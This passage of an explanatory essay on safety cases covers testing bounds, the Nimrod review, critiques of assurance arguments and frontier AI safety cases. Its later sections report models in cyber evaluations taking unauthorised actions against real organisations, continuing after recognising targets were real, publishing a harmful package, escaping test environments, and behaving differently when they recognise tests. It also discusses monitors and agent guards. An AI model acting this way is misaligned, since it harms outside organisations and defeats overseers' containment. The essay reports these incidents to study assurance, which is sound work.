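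Suppose the floor is wet on 1 in 1,000 of the robot's approaches, and the robot hits the obstacle on 1 in 100 wet approaches and never on dry ones, so its real failure rate is 1 in 100,000. Engineers run 10,000 simulations, make the floor wet in half of them, and see about 50 collisions. A wet floor was 500 times as common in the simulations as in reality, so each collision counts as 1/500 of a collision. The weighted total is about 0.1 collisions in 10,000 runs, which matches the real rate of 1 in 100,000. Ordinary simulation would need about 5 million runs to produce as many collisions.

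The estimate depends on how often floors are wet and on the simulator's accuracy. If the floor is actually wet on 1 in 200 approaches, the estimate is five times too low. A cause of failure that the engineers left out, such as a glass door, contributes nothing to the estimate however many simulations they run.

### After a software update

The 3/n bound applies to a system that does not change. If a safety-relevant update arrives every month, Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars drives only about 1.8 million miles with each version. A month without a crash would then support a claim of at most 164 crashes per 100 million miles. That bound is just below the human rate of 190 reported crashes, but far above the human rates for injuries and deaths.

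Waymo therefore combines the miles of all its software versions. The combined record is a reasonable basis for judging the programme's effect so far, but it is weak evidence about the version now on the road. Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes. The next 5 million miles would include about seven such crashes instead of three or four, and Waymo's overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles. Analysing those 5 million miles separately would make the increase easier to detect, but seven crashes could still be bad luck. Scanlon and colleagues discuss using a rolling window of recent miles and giving recent miles more weight. They add that it is hard to define how large a change makes a new version, and that some versions may never drive enough miles for a separate analysis.

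Engineers who use conservative Bayesian inference have to justify their earlier confidence again after an update. This is easy if they changed only the robot's planner and the monitor's proof still holds, but very hard if they retrained the monitor's perception network. Importance sampling handles updates best, because a computer can repeat all 10,000 simulations with the new software overnight. Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend reviewing the hazard analysis whenever a safety-related component changes, since an update may introduce a hazard that the old simulations did not include.

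### New surroundings and repeated conditions

A record from one place may be weak evidence about another. Waymo's cities get hardly any snow, so its 271 million miles are no evidence about driving in snow. Bayesian inference has the same limit, because it also assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones. With importance sampling, engineers can adjust the weights if a condition becomes more common, but only if they have already simulated that condition. For example, if the warehouse floor is now wet on 1 in 100 approaches, the estimated failure rate rises to 1 in 10,000 without any new simulations.

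All the calculations also depend on how independent the trials are. Suppose the robot's 10,000 recordings consist of 100 approaches to each of 100 objects, and the network either recognises an object every time or never does. There are then only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. A fleet has a similar problem if all its cars receive the same faulty map on the same day, because hundreds could fail at once after years without a failure. Earlier confidence in the software does not make repeated tests independent. In importance sampling, the engineers can draw the conditions independently, but every run uses the same simulator. If the simulator overstates the floor's grip, more runs make the estimate more precise but do not correct the error.

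### Failure rates that tests can support

The table shows how long a failure-free test has to last for 95 per cent confidence, if the systems run day and night and nobody changes the software.

| At most one failure in | Time on one system | Time on 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100,000 hours | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 million hours | 340 years | 4 months |
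| 10 million hours | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 billion hours | 340,000 years | 340 years |

A developer with a few prototypes can show by testing alone that a system fails at most once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. Even this requires tests that represent real use and a reliable way of recognising failures. With a thousand systems, testing can show a rate as low as one failure in one million to ten million hours, but few developers have that many systems before they start a service. Other evidence must therefore justify the first deployment, as Waymo's written safety case is meant to do.

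At 25 miles per hour, the rates for human drivers that Kalra and Paddock used are equivalent to one reported injury in about 52,000 hours and one death in about 3.7 million hours. A large fleet therefore drives enough to give a good measure of its injury rate, and may eventually drive enough to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The public may expect much more. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, the former head of Volkswagen, as saying that even a tenfold reduction in deaths would be nowhere near enough. Showing a tenfold reduction would take at least 2.75 billion miles without a death, all with essentially the same software.

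A claim that the failure rate is below about one in ten million hours has to rest on evidence other than failure-free testing. For compact software such as the braking rule, this evidence can be a proof, with tests to check its assumptions about the brakes and sensors. If engineers can't analyse a learned component well enough, they have to base the claim on a guard they can analyse, or limit the component to a narrower use in which failures do less harm.

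## Whether an assurance argument can be judged independently

When testing can't show that failures are rare enough, someone has to judge whether the rest of the argument is strong enough to compensate. Supporters of assurance cases think reviewers can do this well, because a written case lets them examine each claim and its evidence. Critics reply that the people who write a case want approval, so they collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached, and that reviewers easily start thinking the same way. Both sides cite the loss of a British military aircraft.

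### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the background to the accident and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints his executive summary. He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, collected in a bay beside a fuel tank, and ignited on a hot-air duct. The manufacturers had created this danger by fitting the duct in about 1969, adding equipment to it in about 1979, and installing permanent refuelling gear in about 1989.

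Military regulations had required safety cases for such aircraft since September 2002. According to an extract from the review in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books), the Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost over £400,000. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and criticised all three organisations involved.

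| Organisation | Role | Failings |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | carried out the first two phases | left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and deliberately did not disclose the scale of this to its customer |
| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team | managed the work and carried out the third phase | did not read BAE's reports carefully, and rated the fire hazard from the duct "Tolerable" |
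| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | independent adviser | signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports |

The fire hazard was in the file as H73, but BAE had left it open and unclassified. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

Haddon-Cave traced much of the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Such a record is weak evidence about the risk of a rare fire, and some of it predated the refuelling gear. He also blamed years of cost-cutting and reorganisation, which had distracted the Ministry from airworthiness.

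BAE responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The physical evidence was limited. Investigators took photographs and recovered crucial recording equipment, but enemy presence cut short their work at the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. But whatever started the fire, the reports had not been read and the hazards had not been assessed.

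Critics of safety cases see the Nimrod as proof that a case can create false confidence. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* cites it as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which staff work on arguing that a system is safe and neglect making it safe. Supporters can cite Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He wanted to reform safety cases and rename them "Risk Cases". Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* says he wanted them to be, among other things, succinct, home-grown and easy to understand. In a later speech, the Judiciary of England and Wales' *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he said that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations.

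Nobody can test whether a better safety case would have saved the aircraft, but there is much stronger evidence for the narrower conclusion that writing a doubt down achieves nothing if the people who approve the case don't read it. Assurance 2.0 requires authors to keep every defeater on file, but H73 was already on file.

### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of safety cases. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) discusses how regulators decide whether a system is safe enough and what evidence they require. Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that the problems she identifies are similar to those Haddon-Cave found.

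In the warehouse robot example, this bias could lead an engineer who has to support the claim "the robot reports every obstacle" to record 10,000 approaches to boxes and shelves but never think of glass doors. An engineer asked to make the robot crash is more likely to think of them. Andrew Rae recalled in a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers that Leveson had also suggested that regulators come to share the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of acting as adversaries. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, considers it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of the bias.

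The alternative Leveson's supporters usually have in mind is for regulators to require specific preventive measures during development and check that the developer has carried them out. Leveson also developed a hazard analysis method called STPA, in which engineers start from an accident and work out which commands could lead to it. For the robot, they would ask what happens if the brake command never comes, comes too late or ends too soon. A rule can also be easier to check than an argument. A ban on hot ducts where fuel can collect would have exposed the Nimrod's flaw if somebody had checked the modified aircraft against it.

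Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld replied to Rae in *NYTimes* (2014), asking why the engineers who assess civil aircraft don't suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a big problem. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reported that some companies present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to assessors who require a safety case. The contributor saw no systematic bias in the second group. This is one person's impression, and biased assessors might not look biased to a colleague.

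A stronger reply is that prescriptive standards also contain arguments but leave them unstated. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, makes this point about DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. Suppose a rule requires the warehouse robot to stop within 1.2 metres from 2 m/s. Whoever wrote the rule must have assumed that the robot will see obstacles in time and that real floors resemble the test floor. The rule's writers have no particular robot to defend, so they may be less biased than its developer. But an inspector who sees only that the robot passed can't tell when those assumptions no longer hold, and they could often fail for a new kind of machine.

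### Fallacies in three published safety cases

An unbiased reviewer must still be able to recognise a bad argument. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) examined three publicly available safety cases. Two of the researchers read each case separately and marked reasoning they considered faulty, then agreed on a final list.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Marked by both | Total |
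|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical spacing between aircraft over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store in Swiss clay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Air traffic management for all European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

In the first case, four statements supported the claim that there was enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of them said only that somebody had specified parts of the training. This is like supporting a claim about the robot's brakes by pointing out that a brake test procedure exists. In the third case, the authors argued that the whole airspace was safe because each region was, without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

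The two reviewers agreed on only 8 of the 45 fallacies. Part of the difference arose because the first case repeated one faulty inference, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few times. But each reviewer also found a different pair of ambiguous passages in that case.

The study shows that flawed reasoning gets into published safety cases, and suggests that a single careful reader misses much of it. It covered only three cases, chosen partly because non-specialists could follow them, and two were preliminary documents, so it can't show how common such flaws are. It also didn't examine whether the systems were unsafe. Another post, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), points out that a system can be acceptably safe even if the argument for it is badly flawed.

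Greenwell and colleagues drew on their findings and earlier lists to define 33 types of fallacy that engineers without training in logic can look for. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) classifies the doubts that arise about real cases.

### Calculating confidence in an argument

Reviewers disagree widely, but formulas for calculating how much confidence an assurance case deserves can also be unreliable. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such formulas. Starting from the proposers' own examples, they looked for situations in which each formula gives an implausible answer, and found them for nine. They had no suitable worked example to build on for the other three.

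One of the formulas starts with a reviewer's judgement of how far each piece of evidence is sufficient, on a scale from 0 to 1. To combine the scores for separate hazards, it takes their weighted average, and its authors used equal weights. Suppose a system has 21 hazards. Formal proofs deal with the first twenty and score 0.8 each, while an analysis and tests of the last one together score 0.815. The overall score is

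(20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21 ≈ 0.801

Now someone discovers that the engineers typed the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so that proof shows nothing. Its score falls to 0.05, and the overall score becomes

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 ≈ 0.765

Nobody has shown that hazard 20 is under control, but the case still passes by the standard its proposers used because the nineteen good proofs outweigh the bad one in the average. An average like this could also have hidden the Nimrod's fire hazard.

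The score also depends on how the engineers count hazards. If they describe the first nineteen as a single hazard, the formula gives (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 3, or about 0.56, although the system and the evidence have not changed. Using the lowest score instead of the average would avoid both problems, but one poorly supported claim about a minor hazard would then give the whole case a low score.

Another proposal has the opposite weakness, because a very serious doubt barely changes its result. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent, the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90 to 86 per cent.

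The evidence for the formulas is thin. For one proposal, the researchers asked 31 master's students to assess short arguments. The formula's results differed from the students' answers by about as much as a student's own answers differed when assessing the same argument twice. This is encouraging, but the researchers used the same experiment to set the formula's parameters and to test it. In a survey about another proposal, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and the rest were neutral.

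A formula that fails in some cases could still be better on average than human judgement. Graydon and Holloway accept this, but say the formula's supporters need experiments or historical studies to show it. Until such studies exist, assessors have good reason to look for the weak evidence behind a low score, but little reason to approve a system because its score is high.

### Evidence that assurance cases work

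Habli and colleagues, whose university, York, developed one of the main notations for safety cases, describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as weak. The main review of how effective safety cases are relies on published literature and interviews, and the literature contains very few systematic experiments. Habli and colleagues consider accounts of large projects that used safety cases successfully to be little more than detailed anecdotes.

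They give several reasons for the lack of evidence on whether safety cases work. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and managers don't want to pay for the same safety work twice so that researchers can compare two methods. Serious accidents are also too rare to count over a short study. These problems affect every approach to safety, so the lack of evidence doesn't favour prescriptive standards either. It is more useful to ask whether a safety case improves safety more than other work costing the same.

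Whether an assurance argument can be judged independently may depend on the regulator. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists, among published criticisms of safety cases, that their value depends on the regulatory culture around them. A safety case may be worth writing if it would withstand a demanding regulator's scrutiny, but it can become the box-ticking that Haddon-Cave described if nobody will challenge it.

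Habli and colleagues outline a study of aircraft software that would compare an explicit safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the records that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first ask whether each method improved engineers' understanding of how software failures contribute to hazards, then count safety events caused by software over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest that a clearer argument could plausibly make little difference for conventional wheel-brake software but reduce such events when software taxis an aircraft with no pilot. This result is hypothetical, but it would support using assurance cases for autonomous systems in particular.

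### Independent reviewers and indicators in service

Supporters of assurance cases usually propose independent review as a remedy for bias, and UL 4600 requires it. The flawed Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, so appointing one is not enough. Reviewers also need time, access to the evidence and the authority to refuse approval.

Reviewers may also need a shorter document. A safety case for air traffic control can run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a widely used four-stage procedure in which reviewers work out what the argument is, check its notation, check that it is expressed fully enough, and only then try to defeat it. In a very long case, they can use up their time checking presentation before they reach the last stage. They also usually know less about the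 system than its developers do.

Adding reviewers helps only if they notice different things. Suppose each reviewer finds 40 per cent of the flaws in an assurance case. If all the flaws are equally hard to find and the reviewers work independently, three reviewers together miss about 22 per cent. But suppose half the flaws are fairly obvious, and each reviewer has an 80 per cent chance of finding them, while the other half concern something none of the reviewers knows about, such as how lidar behaves in steam. Each reviewer still finds 40 per cent on average, but three together miss about half. A lidar specialist would help more than several extra generalists.

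Indicators from service, such as measurements showing that the robot brakes less strongly than its assurance case claims, are a useful check because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the argument. The Nimrod duct rupture in 2004 was such a warning, nearly two years before the crash. However, some dangers give no warning, and when one does, somebody still has to connect the event with the claim it contradicts and act on it.

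### Language models as reviewers

Reviewing by hand is slow and requires expensive experts, so researchers have looked for ways to automate it. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, proposed using software to find faulty reasoning. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules, wrote prompts from them, and had four large language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing.

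They rated the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. Most models did fairly well, with DeepSeek-R1 first and GPT-4.1 second. But the reviews sometimes contained made-up information, and some comments were too general to help a developer. For example, "Provide more evidence about perception" would be a fair comment on almost any robot, but it would not lead a developer to the glass doors. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still needed to refine the results.

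All four models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Better ratings would not settle the question, because a review can be coherent and informative and still miss the one flaw that matters. A model can at least process all 500 pages, whereas QinetiQ did not read the whole Nimrod safety case. But a model given only the written case cannot discover that the brakes are weaker than specified in the data sheet.

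Researchers are also using language models to write assurance cases and to suggest defeaters. If a developer used the same model to write a case and to review it, the review could easily miss the same problems the case missed. Habli and colleagues also suggest that safety cases may work partly because writing one makes engineers understand their system better. Automating the writing could remove that benefit even if the finished document improved.

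### Trials with planted flaws

Researchers could test reviewers by planting known flaws in real assurance cases and counting how many the reviewers find. For the robot, they might remove the glass doors from the recordings, or cite a proof that assumes the computer makes a decision every 0.1 seconds when it sometimes takes 0.2. Some reviewers would receive the full case, and others would receive the same evidence as a hazard log or a completed checklist. Some of the cases would also have to be sound, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

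Greenwell and colleagues planned a trial along these lines, with students and professional engineers, to test whether their list of fallacies helps people spot bad arguments. Such trials avoid the main expense that Habli and colleagues describe, because researchers repeat only the review and don't have to build a system twice. Forty reviewers might be enough. If twenty found 60 per cent of ten planted flaws using the full case, and twenty others found 40 per cent using the checklist, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

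The same trial could test Leveson's objection. The organisers would ask half the reviewers to judge whether the case is acceptable and the other half to describe how the system could cause an accident. If the second group found many more flaws in the same documents, confirmation bias would be a serious problem, and regulators could reduce it by changing the reviewers' instructions. Language models could take the test too, on unpublished cases whose answers could not have been in their training data.

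A trial of reviewers can't show whether strong cases go with safer systems in service. For that, researchers would have to rate old cases without knowing what happened later, then compare the ratings with incident records. Accidents alone would probably be too few to test the ratings. Suppose raters judge 50 cases weak and 50 strong, and five systems with weak cases later have a serious accident, against two with strong cases. That difference could easily be due to chance. Claims that turned out to be false in service would be more informative. If 25 of the weak cases and 10 of the strong ones contained such a claim, the ratings would clearly have some predictive value. Graydon and Holloway suggest a similar historical test for confidence formulas, but note that safety arguments are generally confidential, so regulators and companies would have to give researchers access to their files.

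## Whether the methods carry over to general-purpose AI

Developers of large language models have also begun to write safety cases, although their models are not confined to one setting. A general-purpose model can answer medical questions, translate contracts and write software. It can also act as a software agent by calling tools such as a web browser or a payment system. Some researchers want developers of the most capable models, called frontier models, to argue for the safety of each model, as the operator of an oil platform does for the platform. Sceptics doubt that such an argument can be strong enough, because the braking robot's safety case relies on measurements and limits that have no obvious equivalent for a language model.

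### The case for frontier safety cases

In an early proposal, *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) took the safety case from six British industries and set out how an AI developer could build one about catastrophic risks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. According to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, a survey of researchers in the field, a safety case makes that reasoning explicit, puts the burden on the developer and can change with the technology. The researchers disagreed about whether safety cases would make frontier AI much safer.

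The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, sees safety cases as a way to hold developers to their own commitments. Most frontier developers have published a safety framework that lists the main risks and how they will be measured and reduced. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues argue in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that developers can use a safety case to put these plans into practice. Hilton and colleagues list open questions about the method in *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety*, also from the institute. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) re-examine the foundations of these proposals from the older safety-case tradition at York, where Goal Structuring Notation began.

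OpenAI took up the idea after a series of incidents with its own agents. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In such a run, the model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

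Several of OpenAI's guidelines resemble methods described earlier. Bu Shuqing of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reports that a second staff member looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time, which is a simple form of run-time assurance. Pausing is a fairly good fallback because it mainly delays the run.

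The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has since introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but thinks that following all of them would still not make a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of risks, which is also a concern in Assurance 2.0.

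### Five conditions compared

The methods for vehicles and aircraft work best under five conditions. The table compares the braking robot with a general-purpose model and a hypothetical agent that only handles refunds for an online shop.

| Condition | Braking robot | General-purpose model | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded operating domain | one warehouse with a dry, level floor | whatever users think of asking | one shop's orders |
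| Model of the surroundings | equations of motion and the obstacle's position | none that covers all the people and computers it may affect | order and payment records |
| Measurable safety boundary | v² ≤ 2b(m − x) | no general measure of distance from harm | a daily limit on refunds |
| Safe fallback | full braking | refusing or stopping, which may come too late | holding a payment until a person checks it |
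| Independent failures | brakes and monitor separate from the planner | safeguards inside the model share its mistakes | a payment check in separate software |

A failure-free record is weaker evidence when a system's domain is wide. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from Philip Koopman in which two systems each fail about once in a million demands. The first has 100 serious faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million demands. The second has 100,000 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 billion demands. After a billion demands, the first system's developers have seen nearly all its faults and can repair them, while the second's have seen only about 1 per cent. If a general-purpose model is like the second system, repairing every failure that users report will hardly make it safer.

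A guard may also lack the facts it needs to apply a rule. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a request to rewrite an essay, which may come from a student who is plagiarising or from an author writing in a second language. The two requests can be identical, so a guard would have to know who sent them to tell them apart. Bloomfield and Rushby also think current models have no real understanding of the world, but a model that had it would still need this information.

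The robot's monitor can measure how close the robot is to a collision, but there is no comparable measure of how close a command's wording is to causing harm. "Delete the backups older than thirty days" and "delete the backups newer than thirty days" differ by one word, and the second could destroy a company's only usable copies. Software can estimate how harmful a command looks, but a small change in the estimate doesn't correspond to a known change in the danger. A falsification tool guided by such a score has the same problem as one that searches across a hidden mode switch.

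Stopping is a weaker fallback for an agent than for the robot, which avoids the harm if it brakes before the obstacle. An agent that stops after sending a confidential file can't recall it, and one that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. It is also doubtful that an agent's guardrails are independent of the model they check. Bloomfield and Rushby object that guardrails built into a model rely on the same interpretation of the situation as the model's actions, so a misreading can make both fail.

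The refund agent does much better in every row, so whether a system's use is narrow or general matters more than whether it is a moving machine or software.

### Checking an agent's actions against written rules

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that general rules built into general-purpose tools cannot provide assurance, but that guards outside the model can help once somebody knows the application. They want model developers to provide connections through which application builders can attach such guards. For example, a conventional analysis tool can check a schedule or a piece of software that a model produces, regardless of how the model arrived at it. This works less well for designs so original that the tool cannot analyse them.

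For an agent, the guard can check each tool call before it takes effect. The shop might write its rules in this form:

| Before the agent | The checker requires | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| issues a refund | an order in the records, and an amount no higher than the price paid | block the refund |
| takes the day's refunds above £1,000 | approval from a member of staff | hold the refund |
| sends an email | the address given with the order | block the email |

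The second rule acts one step early, like the robot's monitor. If the shop has refunded R pounds today and the agent proposes a refund of r pounds, the checker allows it only if R + r ≤ 1,000. A blocked refund adds nothing to the total, so the checker needs no equivalent of the robot's stopping distance. It can still fail if there is a delay between the check and the payment. Suppose R is 900 and two copies of the agent each propose a refund of £100. If both checks read the total before either payment is recorded, both pass, and the total reaches £1,100. To prevent this, the checker has to reserve the money as part of the check.

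The first rule would let an agent refund £40 four times on a £50 order, because each refund is below the price paid. The rule should limit the total refunded on each order. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, after a new model built to work for long periods behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused internal use of the model and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, because checking each action separately was not enough.

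Other harms fall outside the rules. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that a cake contains no nuts, the email still passes the check because it goes to the right address. A checker can require the agent to use only approved allergy text, but then the agent can't answer questions that text doesn't cover.

A test of such a checker has to count the legitimate tasks it stops as well as the violations it blocks. In a hypothetical example, the agent attempts a forbidden action in 100 of 10,000 tasks. One set of rules blocks 90 of these and also stops 50 of the 9,900 legitimate tasks. A stricter set blocks 99 but stops 1,980 legitimate tasks, a fifth of them. The F-16's designers faced the same trade-off with nuisance interventions. Staff who have to release 1,980 held tasks by hand may soon approve them without reading them.

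### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability

If nobody can write rules for every use, a developer can try to show that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* discusses this kind of argument. For the claim "this model cannot break into a well-defended computer network by itself", it might go as follows:

1. Experts list the tasks that such an attack would require.
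2. Testers give the model easier versions of these tasks, with good tools and many attempts.
3. The model fails the easier versions.
4. The developer concludes that it would also fail the real ones.

The evidence includes the test results and a record of how hard the testers tried. Testers usually switch off safeguards that would make the model refuse, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. The last step of the argument resembles inferring that a robot that stops in time from its top speed will also stop in time from lower speeds. This inference is less secure for a general-purpose model, which may fail a task that people find easy and succeed at one they find hard.

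Repeated failures in testing also do not rule out rare successes. If the model fails all of 100 independent attempts, the 3/n bound puts its success rate below about 3 per cent. A model with a 1 per cent success rate would fail all 100 attempts more than a third of the time, yet would succeed about 100 times in 10,000 attempts by users.

The main defeater is that the tests may understate what the model can do. Outsiders may find better instructions or tools than the testers had. The model may also behave differently because something in the test reveals that it is a test. More tests of the same kind would not remove this doubt, just as 100 recordings of the same object don't count as 100 independent trials. Under OpenAI's guidelines, according to The Indian Express, developers should track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds above which work must stop.

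Even a sound argument of this type stops holding as models improve. Before February 2025, AISI wrote that capability tests were sufficient for severe risks such as irreversible loss of human control, because models at the time lacked the necessary abilities. It expected much more capable models to need other arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby, who are stricter about the evidence, accept red teams for a first exploration of the most serious risks, but not as assurance against harms as large as those developers themselves describe. They note that assurance typically costs more than development for the most critical aircraft systems.

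### A false assumption about isolation

Testing a dangerous capability can be dangerous, so developers rely on isolation. Until July 2026, the implicit safety argument for many of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests was that a model running without its usual safeguards could not harm anyone, because the targets were fictional and the test environment had no internet connection.

The second premise was sometimes false. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left some environments connected to the internet. In six test runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic discovered all three only when it reviewed its records in late July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything.

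The same mistake weakened several protections at once. It removed the barrier between the models and real systems. The models' instructions also included the false statement that there was no internet access, which gave the models a reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise. Because the exercises seemed harmless, nobody was monitoring them closely enough to stop them. An assessor who had counted isolation, training and monitoring as three independent layers would have been badly wrong. The robot whose proof, simulator and monitor all used the same false braking value had the same problem.

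Claude Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a harmful software package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that the environment was simulated. An unreleased research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic cautions against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents, but they show that a model's conduct can depend on whether it treats a situation as a test. Here the belief that nothing was real made the behaviour worse, whereas the usual worry is that a model behaves better when tested.

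Stopping would not have undone the damage either. The harmful package was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In another incident, a model obtained several hundred rows of an organisation's data.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. This explanation is fair for the broken isolation but less convincing for the four runs that carried on. The six runs were among 141,006 that the company reviewed, so spot checks would probably have missed them. A reviewer who read 1,000 records at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six.

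Better configuration alone would not make a safety argument based on isolation sound. That month, OpenAI's models had escaped from their own test environment through a previously unknown flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unlike a wall around a warehouse robot, isolation for a capable agent has to withstand attempts to find its weak points. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate UK case in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. Because the access was deliberate, a safety argument for that test could not have relied on isolation.

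In September another OpenAI model briefly reached the internet through a misconfiguration, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October with additional safeguards, as Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI now says that nobody should rely on isolation alone. It also has its strongest models try to break out. This is a form of falsification, and as with the robot, failing to find a way out does not prove that none exists.

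### Evidence that would show the methods work

A safety case for an AI model should contain claims that later events can contradict. One such claim might be that a monitor catches 99 per cent of unauthorised actions. Testers could check this by planting 500 harmless imitations of such actions in ordinary work and counting how many the monitor misses. Five misses would fit the claim, and forty would refute it. For the test to be valid, the imitations would have to resemble the unauthorised actions that models really take.

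Developers could address the doubt about test behaviour by comparing it with behaviour in use. If a model exceeds its permissions in 1 of every 1,000 test tasks but in 1 of every 100 similar tasks in use, the tests understate the problem tenfold. Encouragingly, OpenAI reports in its July account that it turned real incidents into new tests, and that models which did better on them also behaved more safely in use. Outsiders would need the underlying figures to check this finding.

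Outsiders are starting to get some access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not reward models for working against their developers and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Apollo will publish its methods and conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers if redactions limit what they can judge.

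Assessors could also rate AI safety cases before release and later count the false claims in each, as in the comparison suggested for older systems. The count would have to include claims that the model is isolated, which developers can test before running it by trying every route out of its environment.
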